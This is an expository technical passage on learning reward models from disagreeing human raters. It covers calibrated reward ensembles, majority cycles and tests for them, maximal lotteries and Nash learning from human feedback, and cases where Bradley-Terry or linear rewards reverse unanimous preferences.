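### Ensembles that match the disagreement

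In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several weighted reward functions without assigning raters to groups. They aim for the weighted share of functions that score y above z to match the share of raters who prefer y to z. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the two shares. If 60% of raters prefer y, the error on that pair is zero when a function with weight 0.6 scores y higher and another with weight 0.4 scores z higher.

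Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt when every true share is known. A fast method would also solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, the problem behind the Kemeny-Young ranking. Approximate calibration needs fewer functions, and a number proportional to 1/ε is enough for an error of ε. The developer can also remove functions with extreme preferences, which makes calibration worse by only a limited amount.

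In practice they train the functions one at a time. The first learns from the shares of raters who preferred each response. Each later function learns from the ensemble's remaining error, and they then adjust the weights. They tested ensembles of up to eight functions, built from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
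| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (from models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower calibration error than any single function could achieve by always choosing the majority's response. The improvement levelled off at around six functions. The functions also ranked new responses differently, so they were not copies of each other.

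The comparison somewhat overstates the ensemble's advantage. A single function that only picks a winner has an error of 0.16 on a pair split 60 to 40. But a Bradley-Terry reward model also predicts a probability, and a score gap of 0.405 matches that split exactly. The ensemble's real advantage is that it can represent patterns across several pairs, such as a majority cycle, that no single set of scores can fit.

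The ensemble's members need not correspond to real people, because different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more responses. Matching shares also doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer a response, so the three populations that split 60 to 40 would all lead to the same ensemble.

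### Policies that keep several answers

Some methods aim to make the policy reflect the population rather than to improve the score. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of raters prefer y to z, RLHF without a KL penalty always produces y, and a tiny change in the data could make it always produce z. They want each response's probability to be at least roughly proportional to the share of raters who rank it first.

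Pairwise data limit those shares but don't determine them. A rater who puts A first also prefers A to each other response, so A's share of first places can't exceed its share in its worst pairwise comparison. For the 23 raters in the earlier example, the limits are 8 first places for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, and the true numbers are 8, 9 and 6. The limits add up to 29, so a policy that chooses responses in proportion to them would give each response at least 23/29, or 79%, of its true share of first places. A developer with full rankings can count the first places directly.

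Producing responses in proportion to their support keeps minorities from being ignored, but it still depends on how many raters prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it. In the third population, if each rater values their less preferred response at zero, y has an average utility of 0.06 and z has 0.40. Producing them proportionally gives an average of 0.196, which is better than always producing y but worse than always producing z.

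If the developer knows something about each user, the policy can give different people different answers. Giving every rater in the third population their preferred response would raise the average to 0.46. Brodkey and colleagues train such a policy for groups that may overlap, using one comparison per user, and prove that it achieves the best possible distortion guarantee within every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy can choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

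They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same distribution over coffees. Both losses are small, which suggests that typical distortion can be far below the worst-case bounds. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's responses.

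### Getting back to one reward

A developer who needs a single reward function can still use most of these remedies, but each requires a further decision.

| Remedy | What it provides | What one reward still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings | An average rating for each response | A common scale for all raters |
| Two comparisons, or best of three | A distribution of rater types | A rule for weighing gains to some against losses to others |
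| Response times | An estimate of strength for each choice | A conversion from speed to utility |
| Distributional reward model | A mean and a spread | A penalty or bonus for spread |
| Plackett-Luce mixture | Scores for each group | Weights and a common scale for the groups |
| Mallows mixture | An order for each group | A way to merge the orders and space out the scores |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several reward functions | A way to combine their scores |
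| Proportional or group-based policy | Probabilities of responses | Nothing, because it replaces the single reward |

Halpern and colleagues describe ways to use an ensemble without merging it. The developer can train one policy for each function, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. A system could also combine the policies' outputs into one consensus answer, so that the compromise is made when the system answers rather than during training.

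To merge group rewards r₁, …, r_N numerically, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, consider the average, the minimum, the maximum and a family of rules in between:

(1/a) · ln((e^(a·r₁) + … + e^(a·r_N))/N).

As *a* approaches zero, this becomes the average. It approaches the maximum when *a* is large and positive, and the minimum when *a* is large and negative. Suppose response y gives each of two equal groups a reward of 2, while z gives one group 3 and the other 1.

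| Rule | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 1 |
| a = −1 | 2 | 1.57 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| Maximum | 2 | 3 |

The value of *a* therefore determines which response the policy learns to produce. Comparison data cannot determine the right value, because that depends on how much a gain for one group should count against a loss for another. Srewa and colleagues treat countries in an international opinion survey as groups, and propose adjusting the weights during training to favour groups that the model has served poorly so far.

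All of these rules also assume that a reward of 2 means the same thing in every group, which fitted scores don't guarantee. Suppose 99% of one group prefer y and 60% of another, equally large group prefer z. Separate Bradley-Terry fits give gaps of 4.60 in favour of y and 0.41 in favour of z, so the average strongly favours y. The first group's larger gap may mean that its members care more about the choice, or only that they are more alike.

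## What happens when majority preferences form a cycle?

Azari Soufiani and colleagues count ruling out cyclic preferences as an advantage of random utility models. This could mean that no single rater's answers form a cycle, that the model predicts no majority cycle, or that groups of real raters never produce one. The 23 raters disprove the last claim, because each has a consistent order but their majorities form a cycle. The other two hold for Plackett-Luce, but equally for the Mallows model, which leads to the Kemeny-Young ranking.

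### What the models rule out

Both models generate only rankings, so no single rater's answers can form a cycle. In a random utility model, the prediction about majorities follows from the score differences. A rater prefers response i to response j when

θᵢ − θⱼ > ζⱼ − ζᵢ.

If the two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is as likely to be positive as negative. More than half of a large population therefore prefers i to j exactly when θᵢ is larger than θⱼ. The majorities follow the order of the scores, so they can't form a cycle.

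Statisticians call this property weak stochastic transitivity. Under the definition in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026), if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k at least half the time. The Condorcet and Mallows models also have this property, because in both models most of a large population ranks the better of any two responses first.

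The proof needs the noise to be the same for every response. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show what can happen otherwise with four dice, whose rolls play the part of noisy scores:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

A random utility model can predict a majority cycle if each response has its own noise distribution. For example, A can beat B, B can beat C, C can beat D, and D can beat A, each two-thirds of the time. Normal noise never produces a cycle, even with unequal variances, because the difference between two normal noise terms is still symmetric around zero.

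In Bradley-Terry, score gaps add up, so if most raters prefer A to B and B to C, the share preferring A to C must be at least as large as either of the other two shares. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this condition, called strong stochastic transitivity. Real preferences can violate it without forming a cycle. In the earlier example of five raters, 60% prefer A to B and everyone prefers B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C, so no set of scores fits all three shares.

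### The same error all the way round

Kemeny-Young resolves the 23 raters' cycle by overriding its weakest majority, which preferred A to B by 12 to 11. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both return the ranking C, B, A, which contradicts that majority and also the one that preferred B to C by 13 to 10.

| Pair | Raters who agree | Bradley-Terry prediction | Plackett-Luce prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
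| A over B | 52% | 44% | 43% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% | 46% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% | 61% |

All three Bradley-Terry predictions are eight percentage points too low. Training stops when each response's expected wins equal its actual wins, so the model must underestimate A's wins against B by as much as it overestimates A's wins against C. The same holds for B and C. With three responses, the error must therefore be the same for all three pairs.

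Successful optimisation therefore doesn't reveal the problem. The gradient is zero, the maximum is global, and the model exactly reproduces every response's total number of wins. Its average logistic loss is 0.687. A model that gave each pair its own probability would reach 0.674, and coin-flipping would score 0.693. A developer who sees only the first figure can't tell how much of the loss comes from raters' disagreement and how much from forcing their preferences into one set of scores.

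### Testing for a cycle

A simple check uses the logarithms of the odds. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity as the departure from this rule. For the 23 raters the sum is

ln(12/11) + ln(13/10) + ln(15/8) = 0.98.

Dividing by three gives a cyclic part of 0.33 on each pair. The rest corresponds to scores of 0 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.30 for C, so the cyclic part is larger than any gap between the scores.

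Full rankings give a more sensitive test. Seventeen of the 23 raters submitted one of the three orders that follow the cycle (A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B). Under the fitted Plackett-Luce model, about half of the rankings would be expected to follow the cycle. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would happen about 3.5% of the time if the model were true, so these data give some reason to doubt that one set of scores describes the group.

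Three raters whose rankings form a majority cycle give almost no reason to believe in a cycle in the wider population. The cycle disappears if the rater with the order A, B, C switches to B, A, C, because B then beats both other responses. A developer who wants evidence that no cycle exists can't get it from the usual tests. Their null hypothesis is transitivity, which a small sample will usually fail to reject. Toyoda's test instead uses intransitivity as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence against a cycle. If three responses had a consistent order and every majority was 60 to 40, the test would need about 105 independent comparisons of each pair to reject a cycle at the 5% level, whereas MultiPref has four raters per pair.

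Many human feedback datasets can't reveal a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests that compare each pair's average result with the fitted score difference. The paper deals mainly with numerical outcomes, such as winning margins in basketball, and proves that the tests have no power unless the data include three inconsistent items that were all compared with each other. A prompt with only two responses can't supply three such items. If a single rater ranks all the responses to a prompt, every pair is compared, but the comparisons can't form a cycle. Finding majority cycles requires several raters to judge the same three or more responses.

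### Why models that allow cycles are harder to fit

A developer could use a model that can represent majority cycles, but Makhijani and Ugander prove that if such a model predicts comparisons from parameters attached to each response, its log-likelihood can't be concave in those parameters.

If a model can represent a cycle, the logarithm of its win probability cannot be concave in the two responses' parameters. Let f(x, y) be the model's probability that a response with parameters x beats one with parameters y, so f(x, x) = 1/2. Suppose that responses with parameters a, b and c form a cycle, so f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above 1/2. If log f were concave, f would also be above 1/2 at the average of these three points. But a, b and c each appear once in first place and once in second, so the average is (m, m) with m = (a + b + c)/3, where f is exactly 1/2.

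So two of the advantages claimed by Azari Soufiani and colleagues are connected. Plackett-Luce is easy to fit partly because it can't represent a majority cycle. Kemeny-Young is hard to compute only when there are majority cycles, which is also when a single set of scores has to contradict a majority.

The theorem allows one kind of model that can represent any cycle and is still easy to fit, which is a model with a separate probability for every pair. But that model can't predict preferences between pairs that nobody has compared, as a reward model must. The log-likelihood of a neural reward model is already not concave in its weights, so its developers lose less by allowing cycles than someone fitting a few free scores would.

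Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, train a model of this kind. It predicts the log-odds that y beats z as

r(y) − r(z) + v(y)ᵀ W v(z),

where r is an ordinary reward, v is a vector that the network computes for each response, and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping y and z reverses the sign of the last term. That term can represent a cycle, like the 0.33 on each pair of the 23 raters' responses. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the method improved on Bradley-Terry in each case reported, by 1.23% with one small language model. The gain is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because the added term also makes the model more flexible in other ways.

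### How often cycles occur

The best evidence comes from elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked how often one candidate beat every other by a majority. When no candidate does, the majority preferences contain either a cycle or a tie.

| Source of rankings | Number | No candidate beats all others |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1.3% |
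| Australian elections | 328 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 26% |

Both US cycles contained one very narrow majority, so Kemeny-Young would override very little to break them. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Resnick beat Manigo by 557. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, the smallest margin in the cycle was 15 votes.

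The online polls are closer to human feedback in size. Those with a majority winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots, compared with thousands of ballots in a typical election. Ties are common in small groups, so they must explain some of the polls without a majority winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes a collection of elections in which ties can be distinguished from cycles. In 86% of them one option beat all the others, and in another 8% an option beat or tied with every other, which leaves 6% with a cycle at the top. For rankings of cities, that share was 35%.

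These counts leave out cycles among responses that all lose to a single top response. Such a cycle makes some scores wrong, but it matters less for training because the policy moves towards the top response.

Whether a cycle can form also depends on how raters differ. Suppose they disagree only about length, and each prefers the response closer to their ideal length. The raters who prefer the longer of two responses are then those whose ideal is above the midpoint between the two lengths. The median rater is always in the majority, so the majority preferences match that rater's ranking and can't form a cycle. Cycles become possible when raters also disagree about something else, such as how blunt an answer should be.

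Evidence from language models is limited. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two models. GPT-4 beat every other model that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected from the site, although the data violated stronger forms of transitivity. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of the site's conversations with 20 models and found some cycles, including one among three low-ranked models. Each pair of models had only about 174 conversations on average, so chance could easily have reversed a narrow majority. These cycles are also between models across many prompts, so they are weak evidence about cycles among responses to one prompt.

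Nobody seems to have published how often several people's rankings of the same responses form a cycle. Some papers test their methods on artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and created cycles by judging each pair on a different quality. OpenAI's collective alignment data, in which many people ranked the same four responses, could be used to measure the actual rate.

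### Many responses and few raters

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They first prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. They then show that with n responses and at least three raters,

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

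where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that the number of raters stays fixed while responses multiply, that every rater ranks all the responses, and that the rankings are independent draws from a single Plackett-Luce model whose weights stay between two positive limits.

A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. If three raters rank three equally good responses, the chance of a cycle is 1/18. With 300 such responses, we can form 100 separate groups of three. The orders within separate groups are independent in this model, so the chance that all 100 groups avoid a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. With only four responses, the chance of any cycle is at most 4/18, or about 22%.

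But the model that generates these rankings has one set of scores, so its population majorities never form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking too few people. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, three raters produce a cycle 3.9% of the time and 101 raters less than 0.01% of the time. If the 23 raters represented a larger population exactly, their cycle would not come from asking too few people, because it would remain after recruiting more people like them. I therefore don't think the theorem supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models can't represent human preferences. It does show that when developers compare many responses with a handful of raters, some of the majorities will contradict each other by chance.

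### A lottery over responses

Every response in a cycle loses to another by a majority. A maximal lottery avoids this by assigning a probability to each response. A lottery is maximal if a response drawn from it has an expected majority margin of at least zero over a response drawn from any other distribution. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

With three responses in a cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The 23 raters' margins are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A, so the lottery produces A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Its expected margin is zero against every response:

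- **Against A:** (7/11)(−1) + (1/11)(7) = 0.
- **Against B:** (3/11)(1) + (1/11)(−3) = 0.
- **Against C:** (3/11)(−7) + (7/11)(3) = 0.

A policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores is also random if the training includes a KL penalty, but its probabilities are very different. The table assumes that the three responses start out equally likely and that β = 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who put it first | 35% | 39% | 26% |
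| Policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores | 3% | 35% | 62% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |

C goes from the most likely response to the least likely. The lottery's probabilities also differ from the shares of first-place rankings, because the lottery is meant to avoid losing majority votes, not to represent each group in proportion.

Under this formula, a response's probability can fall when a rater moves it up. Suppose one rater changes their order from A, C, B to C, A, B. C's margin over A rises from 7 to 9, and the lottery becomes 3/13 for A, 9/13 for B and 1/13 for C. C's probability falls from 9.1% to 7.7%. B gains, although that rater still puts it last, because the change weakens A, the only response that beats B.

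### Nash learning from human feedback

Linear programming can find the lottery for a short list of responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses for that. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, approximates the lottery through training.

1. The developer trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first.
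2. The language model generates responses and competes against another policy, often an earlier version of itself. Its payoff is the predicted probability that a rater prefers its response.
3. Training continues towards a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither policy can improve its chances by changing. A KL penalty keeps both policies close to the starting model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, for one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. The lottery's distortion guarantee therefore applies to the equilibrium too. However, comparing responses in pairs takes more computation. Huang and colleagues note that when a preference model reads two responses together, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of responses, while models that compute a separate vector for each response avoid this.

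Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. Minority preferences therefore get some probability only when the majority preferences form a cycle. If 55% of raters like a short answer and 45% like a long one, for example, the equilibrium always produces the short answer.

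### Is it acceptable to answer at random?

One objection to choosing at random is that people in the same situation should get the same answer. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague could be told yes on Monday and no on Tuesday only because the random draw came out differently. Random behaviour is also harder to audit, because a tester who sees an acceptable response learns little about what the next user will see.

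Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that a language model already defines a probability distribution over responses. They also consider a perfectly balanced cycle, which gives standard training no basis for favouring any response. Random variation in training then gives one response a slightly higher reward, and the policy moves towards it. The choice is therefore still random, but it is made once, during training, and every user gets the result. Halpern and colleagues add that a lottery over the responses in a cycle reflects a disagreement that any single choice would hide.

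I find this reply convincing for questions of taste or opinion, where each response in the cycle would be acceptable alone. It is much weaker when the responses are different actions. Suppose A and B are two ways of declining a borderline request, and C complies with it. The lottery produces C one time in eleven, but a user who asks ten times has a 61% chance of getting it at least once.

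## What changes when one reward model must score responses nobody ranked?

Bradley-Terry training respects unanimous preferences when it can set each response's score independently, because it can then swap two scores without changing the others. A reward model usually can't make that swap, since it computes every score from the same parameters.

Shared parameters can make some orders impossible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses and a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature is length, a linear reward favours either longer or shorter answers, so only two of the six orders are possible and the medium answer never comes first.

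### A linear model of raters and rewards

Ge and colleagues study a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if the developer froze a language model and trained only its final layer. Each rater has their own weights and ranks responses by the weighted sum. The developer sees only the rankings and has to choose one set of weights for everybody.

Because some orders are impossible, they require pairwise majority consistency only when some weights can produce the majority ranking. In one of their examples, no weights can. Six responses each have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the other two equal to zero, while a seventh has 1/4 on all three features. Each of three raters puts a different response first and the seventh second, so the seventh beats every other response by a majority. But its reward is at most 3/4 of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other six always has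 a reward equal to that largest absolute weight. No linear reward can therefore rank the seventh response first, whatever the training method.

### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. The main counterexample has two features and six responses. Three of the responses, A′, B′ and C′, are near-copies of the other three, A, B and C. Sixty percent of the raters value both features equally, and the rest dislike the first feature and ignore the second.

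| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| A′ | 1.99, 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| B′ | 0.99, 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Every rater prefers C′ to C, but Bradley-Terry training on the complete rankings scores C′ lower, which violates Pareto optimality. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because 60% of raters submit the order A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, which the weights (1, 1) would reproduce exactly.

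The reason is easier to see without the copies. Raters split 60 to 40 on every pair among A, B and C, always in favour of the earlier letter, so the best free scores are evenly spaced, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The only weights that give those scores are 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The model therefore doesn't reward the second feature, although most raters value it and nobody dislikes it. Adding the copies moves the weights only slightly, to about 0.26 and 0.02, which still puts C′ below C.

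In the printed proof, C′ has too little of the second feature for the larger group to prefer it to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the values in the table, which fix the example. The theorem covers many losses besides the logistic, including the hinge and exponential losses. It assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, so unequal sampling of pairs does not cause the result.

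The reversed gap is so small that if C and C′ start out equally likely and β = 10, the ideal policy produces C only about 2% more often than C′. But a linear model also extends the mistake to responses outside the data. A new response D with features −1 and 2 differs from C in the same direction as C′ does, but by 100 times as much. Every rater would value D at 1 and C at 0, yet the fitted reward for D is about −0.21, and the policy produces C about eight times as often as D. Training got this direction wrong even though the rankings contained the evidence that every rater likes it.

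Averaging the raters' own weights, which gives (0.2, 0.6), would have avoided the mistake. Any mixture of the raters' weights with positive shares preserves every unanimous preference, because a response that scores higher under each rater's weights also scores higher under the mixture. The Bradley-Terry weights in this example are not such a mixture.

### Disputed comparisons limit the weights

As with free scores, disagreement between raters keeps the weights finite. Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a finite budget for the size of the weights. Pairs have more influence on how training uses this budget if their features differ greatly or if the direction of their difference is common in the data.

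Even with a single rater, a limit on the length of the reward's weights can make the reward misorder responses. Suppose the rater's weights are 0.5 and 1, and the responses are A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the order is A, C, B. If the reward's weights must have length 1, the logistic loss is lowest at about (1.00, 0.06). Those weights widen A's lead over B and C, which lowers the loss a lot, but they also put C below B, which raises it only slightly.

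In the six-response example, the disputed pairs among A, B and C have feature differences of length 1 to 2.2. Each of these pairs appears about four times, once for each combination of originals and copies. The difference between C and C′ has length 0.02 and appears once, so a unanimous vote on that pair has little effect on the weights.

### Polynomials and small networks

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with only two features and three raters. Their example for degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10.

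In this example, two raters care only about the first feature and the third cares only about the second. Almost all the responses with more of the first feature have less of the second, by a larger amount. The reward that best fits the votes is close to minus the sum of the two features. It orders most responses as the majority does, because a response with more of the first feature usually has a lower sum. But it penalises both features, so when one response has slightly more of each than another, the reward ranks it lower even though all three raters prefer it. The extra responses constrain the polynomial so that it can't curve to fit the one unanimous pair.

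Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for Pareto optimality in neural networks with one hidden layer. For every fixed width of at least two, there is a limit on parameter size at which some dataset produces a violation. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks on frozen features and for transformers of a fixed architecture.

These theorems show that, given a model, one can build a dataset on which it fails. But a developer usually starts with the dataset and can choose a larger model. A wide enough network can give every response in the data its own score, so the guarantees for free scores hold again for those responses, though they don't extend to new ones.

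### Changing which comparisons raters make

A developer can also change the data. With linear raters, whether someone prefers B to A depends only on the direction from A's features to B's. The length of the difference affects the loss but not any rater's choice. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, training a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that nobody compared. The result holds for the logistic loss and many others, provided at least two raters have different directions.

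The proof uses symmetry. If directions are uniform and the length of the reward's weights is fixed, a rater's total loss depends only on the angle between those weights and the rater's own. Suppose every rater likes some direction but the reward does not score it positively. Turning the reward's weights towards that direction can reduce the angle to every rater's weights at once. This lowers every rater's loss, so the original weights were not optimal.

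Even when the directions of the feature differences are uniform, Pareto optimality can still fail if differences are systematically longer in some directions than in others. The developer can easily equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its own length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this changes the weights from (0.26, 0.02) to about (0.1, 1.0), which puts C′ above C and restores the whole majority order.

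However, dividing by length lets a pair of near-copies affect the weights as much as a pair of very different responses, even though the feature difference between near-copies may be mostly noise. Uniform directions are also much harder to achieve than equal lengths. The developer might have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and no one has yet shown how many comparisons a model with thousands of features would need.

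Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting that enforces both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, but the November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper proves only Pareto optimality and shows that majority consistency fails. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. With two groups of raters, the reward would have to follow the first group completely if it made up 51% of raters and the second completely if the first made up 49%, when a developer might prefer to give both groups some weight.

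### Choosing the weights by a vote

Another option is to stop minimising a convex loss over individual votes. Ge and colleagues first consider training on majority labels. This restores pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that no rule that uses only the majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards.

The proof uses nine responses. A majority of raters prefers one of them to each of the others, but no linear reward can rank it first, so the rule has to put some other response above it. For each response the rule could choose, there is a set of five raters whose rankings produce the same majorities and who all prefer the majority winner to that response. The majorities alone therefore don't show which response the rule can put above the winner without contradicting every rater.

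They therefore propose a rule that also uses the unanimous preferences. It adapts the Copeland rule:

1. For each pair, find the response that the majority prefers, and note the pairs on which all raters agree.
2. Give each response one point for every other response that it beats by a majority.
3. Take the response with the most points and check whether any weights put it first without reversing a unanimous preference. If none do, try the response with the next most points.
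4. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then third, until the order is complete.

Each check is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of responses. In the six-response example, A gets 5 points, A′ gets 4, B gets 3, B′ gets 2, C′ gets 1 and C gets 0. The weights (1, 1) produce that order, so the rule returns it.

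The other candidate is linear Kemeny, which picks the linear reward with the fewest disagreements with the raters' rankings.

| Property | Copeland-style rule | Linear Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| Respects unanimous preferences (Pareto optimality) | Yes | No |
| Returns the majority ranking if a linear reward can produce it | Yes | Yes |
| Puts a response first if most raters do | Yes | No |
| Keeps the winner first if a rater moves it up | Yes | Yes |
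| Keeps an order that two separate groups both produce | No | Yes |

Ge and colleagues call the last property separability. It is the same as Young and Levenglick's consistency, and weaker than the property, also called separability, that the ordinary Kemeny rule fails. Linear Kemeny also keeps a winner first when a rater moves it up, though Ge and colleagues don't discuss this. If the rater moves the winner up past k responses, every order with the winner on top has k fewer disagreements with the raters, and no other order's count falls by more than k.

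Linear Kemeny can reverse a unanimous preference because, with shared weights, swapping two responses may also change the order of others. Ge and colleagues construct an example with six raters, 20 responses and seven features. The majority's preferences within seven small sets of responses would require the first weight to exceed the second, the second to exceed the third, and so on, and the seventh to exceed the first. No weights can do this, so the reward must reverse the majority's preferences in at least one set.

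One of the sets contains two responses, and all six raters agree on their order. Each of the other sets contains three responses, and five of the six raters agree on their order. Reversing the unanimous pair leads to 24 disagreements, while reversing any one of the larger sets leads to 30. Linear Kemeny therefore reverses the pair, even though every rater prefers the response it now ranks second. Adding a constraint that forbids this restores Pareto optimality, but the rule then loses the property in the last row of the table.

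The Copeland-style rule has better guarantees, but it assumes that every rater is linear. If that assumption fails, there may be no weights consistent with all the unanimous preferences, and the rule then returns nothing. Both rules produce only an order, which many different weights match, so the gaps between rewards are arbitrary, as with the ordinary Kemeny-Young ranking.

### A simulation of the Copeland-style rule

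Rawat compared the Copeland-style rule with Bradley-Terry training on the six responses. The simulated raters made between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons of each pair, and Rawat repeated each setting with 30 random seeds.

| At 2,000 comparisons per pair | Bradley-Terry | Copeland-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reversed the unanimous preference | 100% | 0% |
| Runs that missed the majority ranking | 100% | 0% |
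| Response most often ranked first | A | A |
| Value of the top response to the worse-off group | −2 | −2 |

More data made Bradley-Terry training worse, because its estimates converged to the wrong weights. The Copeland-style rule found the majority ranking in every run with 100 or more comparisons per pair. Its results matched the unanimous preference at every sample size, but only because the rule imposes such preferences as constraints. A developer with a few noisy judgments per pair would not know which preferences are unanimous.

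The last row of the table matters more for the trained policy. Both methods rank A first, although the smaller group values it at −2, lower than any other response. The Copeland-style rule corrects the order of C and C′ at the bottom but keeps A first. A beats every other response by a majority and has the highest average value, so this is not a defect in the rule. But neither Pareto optimality nor pairwise majority consistency protects a minority from a response it strongly dislikes.

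### Correcting scores one response at a time

Nasipuri and colleagues ask how far a linear reward is from satisfying the two properties. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each response:

reward of response c = w · x_c + e_c,

where x_c is the list of features, w is the list of weights and e_c is the slack. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous preference and every majority preference holds by a margin η. If the majorities form a cycle, the method first drops enough majority preferences to break it, without dropping any unanimous ones. It doesn't assume that raters are linear, so it works where the Copeland-style rule returns nothing.

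The six-response example needs no slack if η is at most 0.01, because the weights (1, 1) satisfy every constraint. The error there comes from the training loss. In the example with features of 0, 1 and 2, most orders need slack because no weights can produce them. The method distinguishes these two causes, which need different remedies.

For m responses, the total slack never has to exceed η · ⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ignoring the features and spacing the scores η apart around zero gives exactly this total. With four responses, the scores would be 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, and their absolute values sum to 4η. The slack therefore depends on the chosen margin, η, and means little without a comparison.

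Slack also doesn't help score new responses, since nobody has computed a correction for them. Only the weights carry over, and the weights with the smallest slack may be poor ones. In one of the paper's examples, with four responses and a single rater, those weights get four of the six pairs wrong, while reversing their sign would leave only two wrong. A second program therefore adds a penalty for each majority preference that the weights alone fail to satisfy by the margin.

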